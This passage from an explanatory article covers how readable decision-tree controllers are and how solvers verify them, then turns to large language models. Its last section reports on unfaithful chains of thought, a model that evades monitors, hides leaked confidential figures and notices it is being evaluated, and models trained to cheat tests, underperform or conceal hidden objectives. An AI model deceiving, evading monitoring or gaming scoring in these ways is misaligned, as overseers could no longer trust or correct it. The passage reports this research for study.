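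After practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 cases and earned extra money for correct answers. They got 13.6 right on average, or 45%. Half of the cases in the pool were valid, so someone who answered "yes" every time would have averaged 50%.

Participants saw some constraints as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. The format had no significant effect on accuracy. Afterwards, people tended to prefer the text. Opinions of the trees were the most divided, with some people finding them the hardest format and others the easiest.

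People erred towards approval. They were right more often than not when the constraints guaranteed a win, but wrong more often than not when blue could lose. Divided by the spread of the results, these differences were 0.82 and 1.12, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large. In a safety review, this is the worse kind of error because the reviewer approves cases that can end badly.

Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A reader of Tree A could make the same mistake by checking only one starting point. Suppose the car ahead keeps a constant speed and braking, as before, takes 3 metres per second off the closing speed each second. From (15, 6), the tree's car ends up 6 metres behind the car ahead with a closing speed of 0, so the reader approves the tree. But from (15, 10), the tree's car crashes in the third second even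 though it brakes the whole time, because the gap shrinks from 15 metres to 6.5 and then to 1.

### Confidence and expertise

Participants in the capture-the-flag experiment also rated their confidence in each answer. They were slightly more confident when they were right, but the effect size was only 0.09, where 0.8 is considered large. A person's confidence was therefore almost no help in predicting whether their answer was correct.

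Thirteen participants rated themselves as familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying systems and proving things about them. People with greater familiarity tended to score higher, but the correlation was modest (a rank correlation of 0.28). The familiar participants were very confident, and they were no less confident when they were wrong. A manager who rechecks only the approvals an expert feels unsure about would therefore miss many of the wrong ones.

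Siu and colleagues compared their results with data that Ben Greenman and colleagues had collected on a related logic. Greenman's participants were students on a logic course and researchers who knew the language, and they only had to say whether one given sequence of events satisfied a formula. They did better than Siu's participants, but they too found mismatches harder to recognise than matches.

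### How far this applies to tree controllers

The trees in the capture-the-flag experiment sorted whole plans into permitted and forbidden ones, using statements about the plans at their nodes. A tree controller, by contrast, gives one action for each state. If the opponents stand still and every move has its expected result, the controller produces exactly one run from each starting position. A person could retrace that run step by step, without having to imagine all the plans that a set of constraints permits.

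For a controller in that game, the task should therefore be easier than the one people failed at. This advantage is smaller when the surroundings can change. If the car ahead may brake at any moment, Tree A has many possible runs from (15, 6), and a reader again has to look for one that ends in a collision. The 45% is a reason to test people on tree controllers before relying on their approval, but it isn't an estimate of how well they would do.

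### Asking readers to show a plan

One possible remedy is to make people work through examples before they answer. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a similar game with 55 people, who each judged ten cases, this time choosing only between valid and invalid. The constraints were in words, and the participants did not see a tree.

Two of the groups had to draw plans that met the constraints before answering. They needed three winning plans to answer "valid" or one losing plan to answer "invalid". For one of these groups, the software rejected any plan that broke the constraints.

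| Group | Correct | Average time | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drawing required | 62% | 20 minutes | 4 of 17 |
| Drawing, no checks | 66% | 36 minutes | 3 of 18 |
| Drawing, plans checked | 67% | 40 minutes | 1 of 16 |

The accuracies and times exclude people who gave up. Drawing roughly doubled the time, but the differences in accuracy were not significant. Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 45% in the first experiment, but allowing for guessing narrows the gap. If people know some answers and pick evenly among the options for the rest, 45% with three options corresponds to knowing about 18% of the answers, and 65% with two options to knowing 30%. The comparison is rough because people in the first experiment clearly didn't guess evenly and the constraints in the second were longer.

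The tendency to approve did not reappear. Accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid cases. Confidence again did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The drawings still show how people can wrongly approve a case. In the group without checks, 34% of the plans broke the constraints. But when a case was invalid, the people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn plans that obeyed the constraints than the people who rejected it. They had understood the constraints well enough to draw winning plans but had overlooked the losing one. Some of the people who correctly rejected a case did so for a wrong reason, because they relied on a losing plan that the constraints ruled out.

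One participant's better method was to imagine that the robot was trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or having software show them automatically. They also wonder whether lawyers or forensic accountants, who look for ways around rules for a living, would do better than experts in logic. With a tree controller, a solver can search for the losing run.

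### Whether experiments favour trees

Researchers often treat the readability of trees as settled. Silva and colleagues call trees "the de facto technique" for interpretable machine learning and cite Lipton among others, but Lipton's paper reports no experiment with readers and doesn't always favour trees.

Such claims are rarely tested in the neighbouring field of temporal logic. Siu and colleagues searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that linked temporal logic with words such as "interpretable", and found 25 that claimed people could interpret the formulas. Three of the 25 cited social science research in support. None built that research into its method, and none asked anyone other than its authors to interpret the results. The count doesn't cover papers on tree controllers, but many of those also report the size of a tree without reporting any test with readers.

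The experiments described here favour trees only for some tasks. People worked faster with a tree than with a simplified network, and predicted a car's behaviour better from a tree than from text. A tree gave them no significant advantage over text or formulas when they judged whole plans. Independent groups would also need to repeat the favourable results, which come from closely connected researchers. Matthew Gombolay co-wrote all three studies in which people read tree controllers as diagrams.

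Those studies used small trees, with a depth of two or three where the researchers report it. They offer no evidence about Ringer and Tokic's copied trees, which had up to 1,024 leaves, or about the 987-node tree for cruise control. In the two experiments on constraints, people did not make significantly more mistakes with longer and more deeply nested constraints, although Siu and colleagues noticed a slight trend in that direction. Small differences in size may therefore not predict well how people will do.

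The three studies also did not compare equivalent trees. Researchers could show half of their participants Tree A's path for (8, 6) and the other half Tree B's, then ask both groups what the car would have done at the same closing speed with a gap of 15 metres. If the Tree A group were more likely to answer wrongly that the car would have held its speed, this would show that a correct path can give people a wrong idea of the rule.

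## Checking a tree controller for safety

A person can retrace a decision correctly without learning whether the car will crash. Suppose, as before, that the car ahead keeps a constant speed and that braking takes 3 metres per second off the closing speed each second. A car closing at 9 metres per second needs 9²/(2 × 3) = 13.5 metres to match the speed of the car ahead.

Tree A follows the same path in the states (12, 9) and (15, 9). The gap is not under 10 and the closing speed is over 5, so the car brakes. From (15, 9), the car slows to the other car's speed with 1.5 metres to spare. From (12, 9), it hits the other car after two seconds, while still closing at 3 metres per second.

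Both paths are faithful to the steps Tree A computed. They are identical because a path shows only which region a state is in, and this region contains some states from which the car can avoid a collision and others from which it can't. Braking at (12, 9) wasn't a mistake, since holding speed would have made the crash worse. Safety depends on the whole run, so checking it requires a model of how the cars move as well as the tree.

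### How a solver checks a tree

Trees suit such checks because every leaf has one action and a region that a few inequalities describe. An engineer can combine each region with the equations of motion and write down the state one second later, $(d', c')$. For Tree A this gives

$$(d', c') = \begin{cases} (d - c + 1.5,\ \ c - 3) & \text{if } d < 10 \text{ or } c > 5 \quad \text{(brake)} \\ (d - c,\ \ c) & \text{if } d \ge 10 \text{ and } c \le 5 \quad \text{(hold speed)} \end{cases}$$

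The 1.5 metres is the distance that braking saves during that second. The engineer writes one copy of this rule for each second of the run, adds the possible starting states and the condition that the gap reaches 0, and passes everything to a solver. If the solver finds numbers that fit, they describe a run that ends in a collision, which engineers call a counterexample. If it proves that no numbers fit, the controller is safe for the whole run from any of those starting states.

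This version checks the gap only at whole seconds. From (0.1, 1), the cars touch during the first second, although the formula gives a gap of 0.6 metres at the end of that second. A careful engineer would therefore add a condition that covers the time between checks.

A drive has no fixed number of seconds, so the engineer also needs an argument that covers runs of any length. The usual method is to find a property that is true at the start and that no step can destroy, known as an inductive invariant. For Tree A, a suitable property is that the following margin is above 0 while the gap is shrinking:

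$$m = d - \frac{c^2}{6}.$$

The margin is the gap that would remain if the car braked from now on. Braking leaves the margin unchanged, and holding speed reduces it. But Tree A holds speed only if the gap is at least 10 and the closing speed is at most 5. In the worst such state, (10, 5), one second of holding leaves a gap of 5 metres and a margin of 5 − 25/6 = 0.83 metres. So a car that starts with a positive margin keeps one until the gap stops shrinking, and in this model the gap never shrinks again.

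This proves that Tree A never causes a collision that braking could still have prevented. The state (15, 9) has a margin of 1.5 metres and is safe. The state (12, 9) has a margin of −1.5 metres, and the proof shows that the car can't reach it from a safe start. The same proof covers Tree B, because the proof depends only on when the car brakes, not the order of the tests.

### What VIPER's developers proved

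Bastani and colleagues, who developed VIPER, checked four of its trees, all of which had earned the highest possible average return in tests.

| Task | Nodes | What the check established | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy version of Pong | 31 | After a repair, the player never loses | Under 5 seconds |
| CartPole, moving to the right | 3 | The pole stays up for the first ten steps | 1.5 seconds |
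| CartPole, balancing on the spot | 3, with formulas in the leaves | The pole returns to upright from nearby states | 3.9 seconds |
| Atari Pong | 769 | How far five states can change before the action may change | Under 2.9 seconds per state |

In the toy game a wall replaces the opponent, and the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to keep the ball from falling through. The game can go on forever, so the researchers used an inductive argument. They set out to prove that a ball in the upper half of the screen always returns there. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves at least 1 unit vertically per step, so the return takes at most 40 steps, and the solver had to consider only those.

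The tree had averaged a perfect score over 50 test games, but the Z3 solver found a game the tree could lose. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The neural network that the tree had copied did not lose in this situation, though Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it would lose in others.

They then examined the counterexample by hand and found a region where the tree took a clearly bad action. They repaired the tree by adding a node at the top that chooses a safer action in that region. As an alternative, they made the paddle one unit longer. With either change, the solver proved that the player never loses.

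The first CartPole proof is much narrower. It covers only the first ten of the 200 steps in a run, so it does not rule out the pole falling at step 11. It also replaces the equations of motion with a linear approximation and assumes that all four features start within 0.05 of zero.

The second CartPole proof concerns stability, meaning that the controller brings the system back to its goal state from anywhere nearby. An earlier tree and the network it copied had both kept the pole up in every test, but neither was stable. Their return depended only on keeping the pole above a certain height, and a swinging pole can stay above it. Bastani and colleagues therefore trained another tree to imitate a method from classical control engineering.

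To prove stability, the solver looks for a quantity that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and always falling, like the energy of a swing with friction. The solver found one for the leaf that contains the upright position, and it covers every state in which all four features are within 0.03 of the goal. This proof also relies on an approximation of the equations of motion, though a more precise one than the first.

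For Atari Pong, the researchers had no equations of motion, so they could not prove that the tree wins. They instead measured robustness, which is how much all the features can change at once without changing the action. A program finds it by calculating the distance from the state to the region of each leaf with a different action and taking the smallest.

A decision can be robust but unsafe, as Tree A shows. At (12, 9) the nearest state in which the car holds speed is (12, 5), so the measurements can be off by almost 4 without changing the action. At (15, 6) they can be off by only 1. Tree A is therefore more robust at (12, 9), which ends in a collision, than at (15, 6), which doesn't. Robustness shows only that a small measurement error would not have changed the decision.

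### Guarantees that a tree inherits

A decision tree that exactly reproduces a computed controller needs no new safety proof, because the solver that filled in the controller's table has already ensured that every permitted action keeps the system safe. dtControl preserves this guarantee by splitting until all the states in a leaf have the same label (Ashok et al., 2020).

Ordinary tree-building programs often stop earlier on purpose, because a tree that fits its examples perfectly tends to do worse on new ones. Stopping early is dangerous when the controller must be guaranteed safe. Suppose a leaf contains 1,000 states, and the car may hold its speed in 999 of them but must brake in the last. If the leaf's action is "hold speed", it is right for 99.9% of its states and can still cause a collision.

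Keeping only one of several permitted actions, as dtControl can, preserves the safety guarantee because the table already allowed every run of the smaller controller. Pruning a tree by its return, as Ringer and Tokic did, can break the guarantee because a new leaf may contain an action that is unsafe for some of its states.

Guarantees of reaching a goal are easier to lose. In the 2021 version of the work, Ashok and colleagues describe a state in which the controller may either stay or move on. Both actions can be part of a plan that eventually reaches the goal, but if the program keeps only the option to stay, the system stays there forever. Engineers can avoid this by computing the table so that every permitted action makes progress.

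The guarantee also applies to the model the solver used to compute the table. For systems with continuous measurements, the solver works with a finite list of rounded states, and engineers need a further step to transfer the controller to the real system. An exact tree neither adds nor removes errors in that step.

### Checking does not require reading

The 769-node tree for Atari Pong is easy for a solver to check, but not for a person. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can always compute the rules behind a VIPER tree's action, even when the tree is too deep for a person to simulate.

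Larger trees also take the solver longer to check. An older copying method needed 7,967 nodes to reach the same perfect score in Atari Pong, about ten times as many as the VIPER tree's 769. Checking the larger tree's robustness took more than ten times as long, but still only 36 to 40 seconds per state. The difference in size doesn't matter to a person who already can't take in 769 nodes.

A neural network for the same game took far longer to check than the tree. A program called Reluplex needed between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the five states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The comparison is imperfect because the two checking programs work differently and the tree had copied a different network.

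Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, isolated the effect of the tree's form by converting networks into trees that choose the same action in every state and timing the verification of each. Verification was up to 21 times faster with the tree for MountainCar and twice as fast for CartPole. They propose keeping the network in control of the machine and using the tree only for the proof, which also applies to the network because both choose the same actions. Nobody has to read the tree, whose splits are weighted sums.

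This makes verification time a doubtful measure of how interpretable a controller is. Kohler and colleagues examined it alongside running time and program size. For each task, they generated 500 random queries about whether any state in a given range leads to an action in a given range. In LunarLander, a useful query would be whether the spacecraft ever pushes towards the ground when it is already low. They reported times only for queries where the solver proved that no such state exists.

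Verification time rose steeply as controllers became slower or larger, but all the controllers in this experiment were small neural networks. Kohler and colleagues left out trees because verifying them requires different software, so the times would not be comparable. They object to the comparison between VIPER's trees and networks for the same reason. They used random queries because, as they acknowledge, nobody knows how to design queries that cover every risk. Each query concerns a single action, so even a perfect answer would not rule out the collision from (12, 9).

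### Trees that succeed by shaking

Even a controller that never fails its task can be unsuitable for a real machine. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) trained a tree of depth seven to imitate a network that balances a pole on a cart. They added random noise to the network's actions while recording, so the data would include recoveries from near-falls. They also gave the tree an extra feature, the pole's angle plus a multiple of its rotation speed, so one split could test where the pole was heading.

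The tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test runs, as the network had. But the network can apply any force within its limits, while each leaf of the tree has one fixed force. With the tree in control, the force switched direction rapidly, which engineers call chattering. The pole kept swinging between two angles, one on either side of upright, and never settled. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that such switching could wear out physical hardware.

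This was a master's seminar project, and its claim to have proved stability mathematically is unsupported because the evidence consists of simulations. The paper also puts the swing at about 0.5 radians to each side, although a run counts as a failure beyond 0.209 radians, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The chattering is plausible because it follows from replacing a smooth response with a few fixed ones. It also matches Bastani and colleagues' finding in CartPole that a perfect return did not mean the controller was stable.

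A person who retraces one step of such a run finds a correct path with a sensible test, such as "the pole is tipping to the right". The shaking is visible only over many steps. Al-Tamari and Kadour suggest smoothing the tree's output with a filter, but the force at each moment would then also depend on earlier outputs, so the current path would no longer fully explain it.

### Faults that people found by inspection

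Researchers often cite the discovery of faults as a reason to use readable controllers. The published cases differ in how much of that discovery came from reading the controller.

| Fault | How it came to light | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong: the paddle can miss a ball near the edge | A solver found it | New node at the top, or a longer paddle |
| Cruise control: the car slows down on an open road | Researchers read the tree | None in the tree, since the model of the cars was wrong |
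| Lava grid: the agent has not learned to look for the goal | Researchers read the tree, in a task designed to reveal this kind of fault | New training with random positions |
| Atari Pong: the agent follows the opponent's paddle | Researchers inspected the agent and changed the game | Removal of an input and new training |

The lava grid is a test of SYMPOL, the method that trains trees directly. The agent has to walk to a goal without stepping into lava, and during training the goal is always in the top right corner. The tree solved the task every time. When Marton and colleagues read the tree, they saw that the agent had learned only to avoid lava and to keep an empty space on its left, which makes it follow the wall. They then moved the goal and the lava to random places, and the agent got stuck.

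Marton and colleagues say that this failure might go unnoticed in a neural network, which would behave the same way. But the environment's designers built it to test for this failure, so anyone using it would have reason to suspect it. Moving the goal would have exposed the fault in any controller. Reading the tree was quicker and also showed what the agent had learned instead.

Reading the tree works especially well for finding this kind of fault because the evidence is in the whole tree. A feature missing from one path may still matter, as the braking example shows. But if no split in the tree tests for the goal or anything related to it, the agent's actions cannot depend on where the goal is. For a small tree, a person can check this in a minute without a solver.

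The Pong case is closer to a real discovery, since *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes the fault as previously unknown. The opponent's paddle in Pong always follows the ball, so an agent can earn a high score by watching that paddle and largely ignoring the ball. Standard neural networks had learned to do this. Images highlighting the important parts of the screen suggested sensible reasons for the networks' actions, but when the researchers hid the opponent, the networks failed even to catch the ball.

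Delfosse and colleagues build agents that first receive a list of the objects on the screen with their positions, then calculate relations between them, such as the distance between two objects. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations, and a program copies the network into a tree. A split in the tree then tests a named quantity, such as the vertical distance between the player and the opponent, so anyone can question it.

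The researchers tested their agents in two altered versions of the game. In one, the opponent is invisible but keeps playing, and in the other, it stops moving after returning the ball. These tests matter because a split on the opponent's position shows that the agent uses that information, but not how badly the agent would play without it.

### Editing a tree

In both cases the researchers repaired the fault by retraining the agent rather than by changing a node. Marton and colleagues retrained theirs with the goal and the lava in random places, and the new tree learned to recognise the goal and walk to it. Delfosse and colleagues removed the distance to the opponent from the inputs before retraining, so that the agent had to rely on the ball.

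Deleting the suspicious split would probably not have been enough, because the branches below a split depend on it. If an engineer deletes the gap test from Tree A but keeps the closing-speed test, the car never brakes at a closing speed of 4 and eventually hits the car ahead. Retraining lets the rest of the tree adapt.

The repair in toy Pong worked without retraining because the fault affected only one region and the researchers knew a better action for it. The new node didn't change the tree's actions in any other state. The researchers still had to rerun the solver, because a different action in one region can lead to states that the old controller never reached.

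With dtControl, an engineer can rebuild one branch with different settings and put it back into the tree. Ashok and colleagues (2021) suggest starting with a very small tree that keeps one action per state, then rebuilding the important branches to keep more of the permitted actions. The cruise-control car could then stay closer to the car in front in the situations where that matters. The tree remains safe as long as every new leaf contains only actions that the table permits.

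An edit can pass the proof and still make a controller worse. Tree A brakes at (8, −4), where the car ahead is pulling away. An engineer might correct this by making the car hold its speed whenever the gap isn't shrinking. The earlier proof still works, because the gap won't start shrinking if the car ahead keeps a constant speed.

But suppose the cars drive at the same speed, 2 metres apart, and the car ahead brakes for one second at 3 metres per second squared. The original tree was already braking, so the gap stays at 2 metres. The edited tree holds its speed for that second, which leaves a gap of half a metre and a closing speed of 3 metres per second. The car then needs 1.5 metres to match the speed of the car ahead, so it crashes. The seemingly unnecessary braking had protected it against braking by the car ahead, which the model left out.

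### What a proof assumes

The proof for Tree A assumes that the measurements are exact, that the brakes always work equally well and that the car ahead keeps a constant speed. Its smallest margin is 0.83 metres, so modest errors are enough to invalidate it. In each row of the table, the controller first reads (10, 5) and therefore holds its speed for one second.

| What differs from the model | Gap after one second | Distance needed to avoid a crash |
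|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 metres | 4.2 metres |
| The gap sensor reads 1 metre too high | 4 metres | 4.2 metres |
| The road is wet, and braking takes off only 2 metres per second each second | 5 metres | 6.3 metres |
| The car ahead brakes for that second at 3 metres per second squared | 3.5 metres | 10.7 metres |

The path is the same in all four cases, but the car crashes in the last three. An engineer can include such errors in the check, for instance by letting the solver choose any sensor error up to 1 metre. The solver would then find the crash in the second row, and the engineer could raise the threshold for the gap. To do this, the engineer has to know how large the errors can be.

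In the published NeurIPS 2018 reviews of the VIPER paper, two of the three reviewers questioned whether the model needed for verification would be available in practice. One considered the proof of correctness the most compelling part of the paper but wrote that a full model is typically not available for real-world tasks. The other doubted that engineers could easily obtain the equations of motion for other problems, or write the required constraints even if they had them. Bastani and colleagues argue in the paper that equations of motion are available for most real robots, including complicated walking ones.

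A proof about a tree holds for the numbers the tree receives. When those numbers come from a camera, safety also depends on the program that extracts them from the image. Bastani and colleagues' tree for Atari Pong receives the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, which another program extracts from the screen. Delfosse and colleagues likewise took object positions from a tool that supplies them for Atari games. If a vision program mistakes a shadow for a car, the tree may brake unnecessarily even though it acts exactly as proved.

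A person who reads the tree can sometimes notice that the model is wrong, which a solver using the same model cannot do. The cruise-control tree that slowed down on an open road met every requirement the engineers had given the solver.

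## Evidence from AI systems too large to read as a tree

Large language models write text and increasingly operate software, and no small tree could replace them. The simplified controllers that Kohler and colleagues tested could not handle even a game with 180 features. A language model's input can run to thousands of words, and the network also forms concepts of its own. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei writes that his company, Anthropic, found over 30 million concepts in one medium-sized model, and he thinks even a small model may contain a billion.

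Rudin's advice to use an interpretable model instead of explaining a black box therefore doesn't help here. People who want to know why a language model did something can read the reasoning it writes or examine the numbers inside the network.

### How written reasoning differs from a path

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text leads step by step to a result, as a path through a tree does. The path consists of the comparisons the computer made, but the text doesn't show the long calculation the network used to produce each word.

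The written reasoning can still affect the answer, because the model uses it as input for what it writes next. Lanham and colleagues tested this by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that the effect on the answer varied substantially between tasks. Written reasoning can therefore be little more than commentary in some tasks, even if it is part of the computation in others.

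### Whether models mention a hint they used

Researchers can test the faithfulness of a chain of thought without understanding the network. They ask a multiple-choice question twice, once with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models mention hints that change their answers, using six types of hint, such as an answer that the user seems to favour. According to Young's summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in 25% of the cases where they had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a longer chain of thought is not evidence of faithfulness. The researchers also trained models in settings where using a hint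 earned undeserved reward. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The share of chains of thought that mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Training method and model family predicted this share better than model size did. These figures depend partly on the scoring method. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, so comparing two studies is a poor way to tell whether models have improved.

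A tree's path would score 100% on this test. If changing one measurement changes the action, the path must contain a test of that measurement, because otherwise every test on the path would have the same outcome and the state would reach the same leaf. The path can still leave out a feature that matters only in combination with another, as Tree A's path does at (8, 6).

Users who see only the final answer learn even less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 answers that a hint had influenced. In 55.4% of these cases, the chain of thought referred to the hint but the answer did not, while the reverse happened in only 0.5%. The count relied on keywords, so some of these references may have been passing remarks.

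Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, set a stricter standard. They gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, and asked for advice on matters like a county vote on resettling refugees. The chain of thought counted as faithful only if it recorded the decision to adapt the answer to the preference. They then calculated how often a model adapted its answer without recording this:

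$$\text{unrecorded} = \text{share of answers that follow the preference} \times (1 - \text{share of those that record it}).$$

Suppose half of the answers follow the preference. If the chain of thought records the decision in 80% of those answers, 10% of all answers follow the preference without a record. If it records the decision in only 20% of them, the share rises to 40%.

Every model recorded the decision less often when the preference came from a software tool, such as an email search, than when the same words were in the user's message, with differences of 8 to 77 percentage points. Models also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes. Software agents get much of their information in these ways. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the difference between the two channels by at most 7 points.

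### What a monitor can still detect

An incomplete account may be good enough to catch misbehaviour. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measured whether a person could follow a model's written reasoning and whether that reasoning contained everything needed to reach the same output. Several leading models scored highly on both. But a high score on the second measure doesn't establish that the model used that reasoning to reach its output. Similarly, Tree B's path at (8, 6) is a complete argument for braking, but Tree A doesn't decide that way. Emmons and colleagues also say that their method can't replace tests with models that try to evade monitoring.

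OpenAI published results from both kinds of test when it released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how a second model, the monitor, answers questions about what Astra did. These questions cover whether a hint or another change to the input influenced Astra's answer, which steps Astra took on a problem with few possible solutions, and whether it exploited a flaw in a task's scoring.

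Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when the monitor saw only the chain of thought, and generally also when the monitor saw everything. Most of the drop came from Astra's shorter chains of thought, some of which were empty or nearly so. In two of the test environments, the drop persisted at equal length. In one of these, a set of health questions, the change to the input shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of that change. A dashboard has the same problem if it displays a short gap as the reason when the network reacted to brake lights.

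When the monitor saw only actions, Astra scored higher than its predecessor, but part of the improvement came from a test in which both models leaked the same confidential figures and Astra hid them more clumsily.

When instructed to avoid detection in tests, Astra sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence that it could hide the reasoning it needed for a task in unrelated text, which suggests that the risk is mostly limited to tasks the model can do without writing anything down. However, Astra can do many more such tasks than earlier models.

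OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment, the model's own inclination to act as intended, the "primary lever" against harmful behaviour, and treats monitoring as an additional layer of protection. As evidence that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, OpenAI reran 54,218 past coding tasks in simulation, and a monitor flagged 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by its predecessor. This evidence of alignment therefore depends on monitoring, and a model that is harder to monitor might receive fewer flags for that reason alone.

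The chain of thought was still useful to outside testers. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning referred to being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. Without access to the reasoning, testers might have taken those low rates as evidence that Astra was aligned.

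Future models may write down less of their reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, notes that some designs reason in strings of numbers instead of words, which limits what anyone can see even if nobody trains the model to hide anything. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), safety experts worried that Astra's design would encourage other companies to go further in this direction. OpenAI is fairly confident that the design did not cause Astra's increased control over its chain of thought. A new design doesn't always make monitoring harder. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) tested a model that generates text in an unusual way and found it about as easy to monitor as its ordinary counterpart, although it wrote less reasoning.

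### Looking for hidden faults inside a network

Researchers can instead examine the network itself by recording the numbers it calculates while it processes a text and searching them for patterns that correspond to concepts. A common tool, the sparse autoencoder, separates these numbers into features that people can often name. To test whether such tools help, researchers deliberately give a model a fault and ask others to find it.

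Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game of this kind in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in how its training scored answers. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong, and three found the objective. Amodei, whose company took part, writes that some of the successful teams made productive use of interpretability tools. But one model and four teams are too few to measure how much those tools contributed.

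Later studies varied the method. Taylor and colleagues used models that deliberately underperformed and found that inputs and outputs alone were not enough to identify them. Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with software agents, which can repeat an investigation as often as needed.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used such an agent on 56 models. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained it not to confess. The agent could always talk to the model and in most conditions had one other tool. It made 16 attempts per model with each tool and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

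| Additional tool | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent only talks to the model | 35.5% |
| Text completion | A helper model writes varied fragments for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| User sampling | A helper sets up conversations, and the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | A helper chooses the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | The tool changes numbers inside the network to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

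The three best tools work entirely from outside the network. Tools that look inside the network raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but made the agent slightly worse on models with stronger training against confessing. Honesty steering did harm because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

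In one case, examining a model's internals helped the agent find a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in only one of 16 attempts by talking to the model. With a sparse autoencoder, it noticed features related to regulation, asked the model about them and found the bias in eight attempts. With text completion, it found the bias in 15.

Having the evidence was often not enough. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the results the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Similarly, a reader of Tree A can overlook the questionable braking at (8, −4).

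Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that faults added by a short round of extra training may be easier to find than faults that develop during ordinary training. They also think more capable agents may make better use of the tools. OpenAI is investigating alternatives to reading the chain of thought, according to its system card for Astra, including activation monitoring, which looks for warning signs in the numbers inside the network.

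### The dispute over interpretability as a safeguard

In April 2025, Amodei argued that training could produce a model that deceives people, and that such a model would also give reassuring answers when questioned. He therefore wants to look inside the model, and hopes for a "brain scan" that would have a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to reliably detect most problems by 2027, and Amodei would bet on a reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years.

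Amodei's best example resembles a path through a decision tree. When someone asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, researchers can watch the concept "Dallas" activate "Texas", which together with "capital" activates "Austin". They have traced only a small number of such chains, mostly by hand, and Amodei expects a model to contain millions.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, once agreed that interpretability was a realistic way to make powerful systems highly reliable. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he explains why he changed his mind. He accepts that a deceptive model could fake its outputs, but argues that people apply this scepticism to outside tests and not to interpretability. Networks store many concepts in overlapping groups of neurons, and the tools that separate them make errors. Proving that a network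 contains no mechanism for deception is also extremely hard, because researchers may have missed it. Nanda still wants interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards.

He trusts written reasoning more, at least for tasks at the limit of a model's ability, because the model probably needs the text to store intermediate results. OpenAI's findings on Astra fit this argument, but they also show its weakness, which is that fewer harmful tasks will be hard enough to require written reasoning as models improve.

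Some replies to Nanda defend interpretability. One commenter argues that researchers who understood 99.9% of a network could replace it with what they understood, leaving out the remaining 0.1%, where a mechanism for deception might be. Engineers do this when they install a tree copied from a network and delete the network. Another commenter answers that explanations so far account for at most 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts they address. Nanda adds that many pieces that each make sense may combine in unexpected ways.

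Another reply is that results from auditing games, such as those of Sheshadri and colleagues, may underestimate tools that look inside a model. Companies put much more effort into making their products sound friendly than researchers put into their test models, so a real product's outputs may reveal less about its faults, and the numbers inside it may be more informative by comparison. This objection is reasonable, but nobody can confirm it with an auditing game until the test models have had similar training. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* also drew the suggestion that interpretability could check whether a chain of thought is faithful, which would combine the two approaches.

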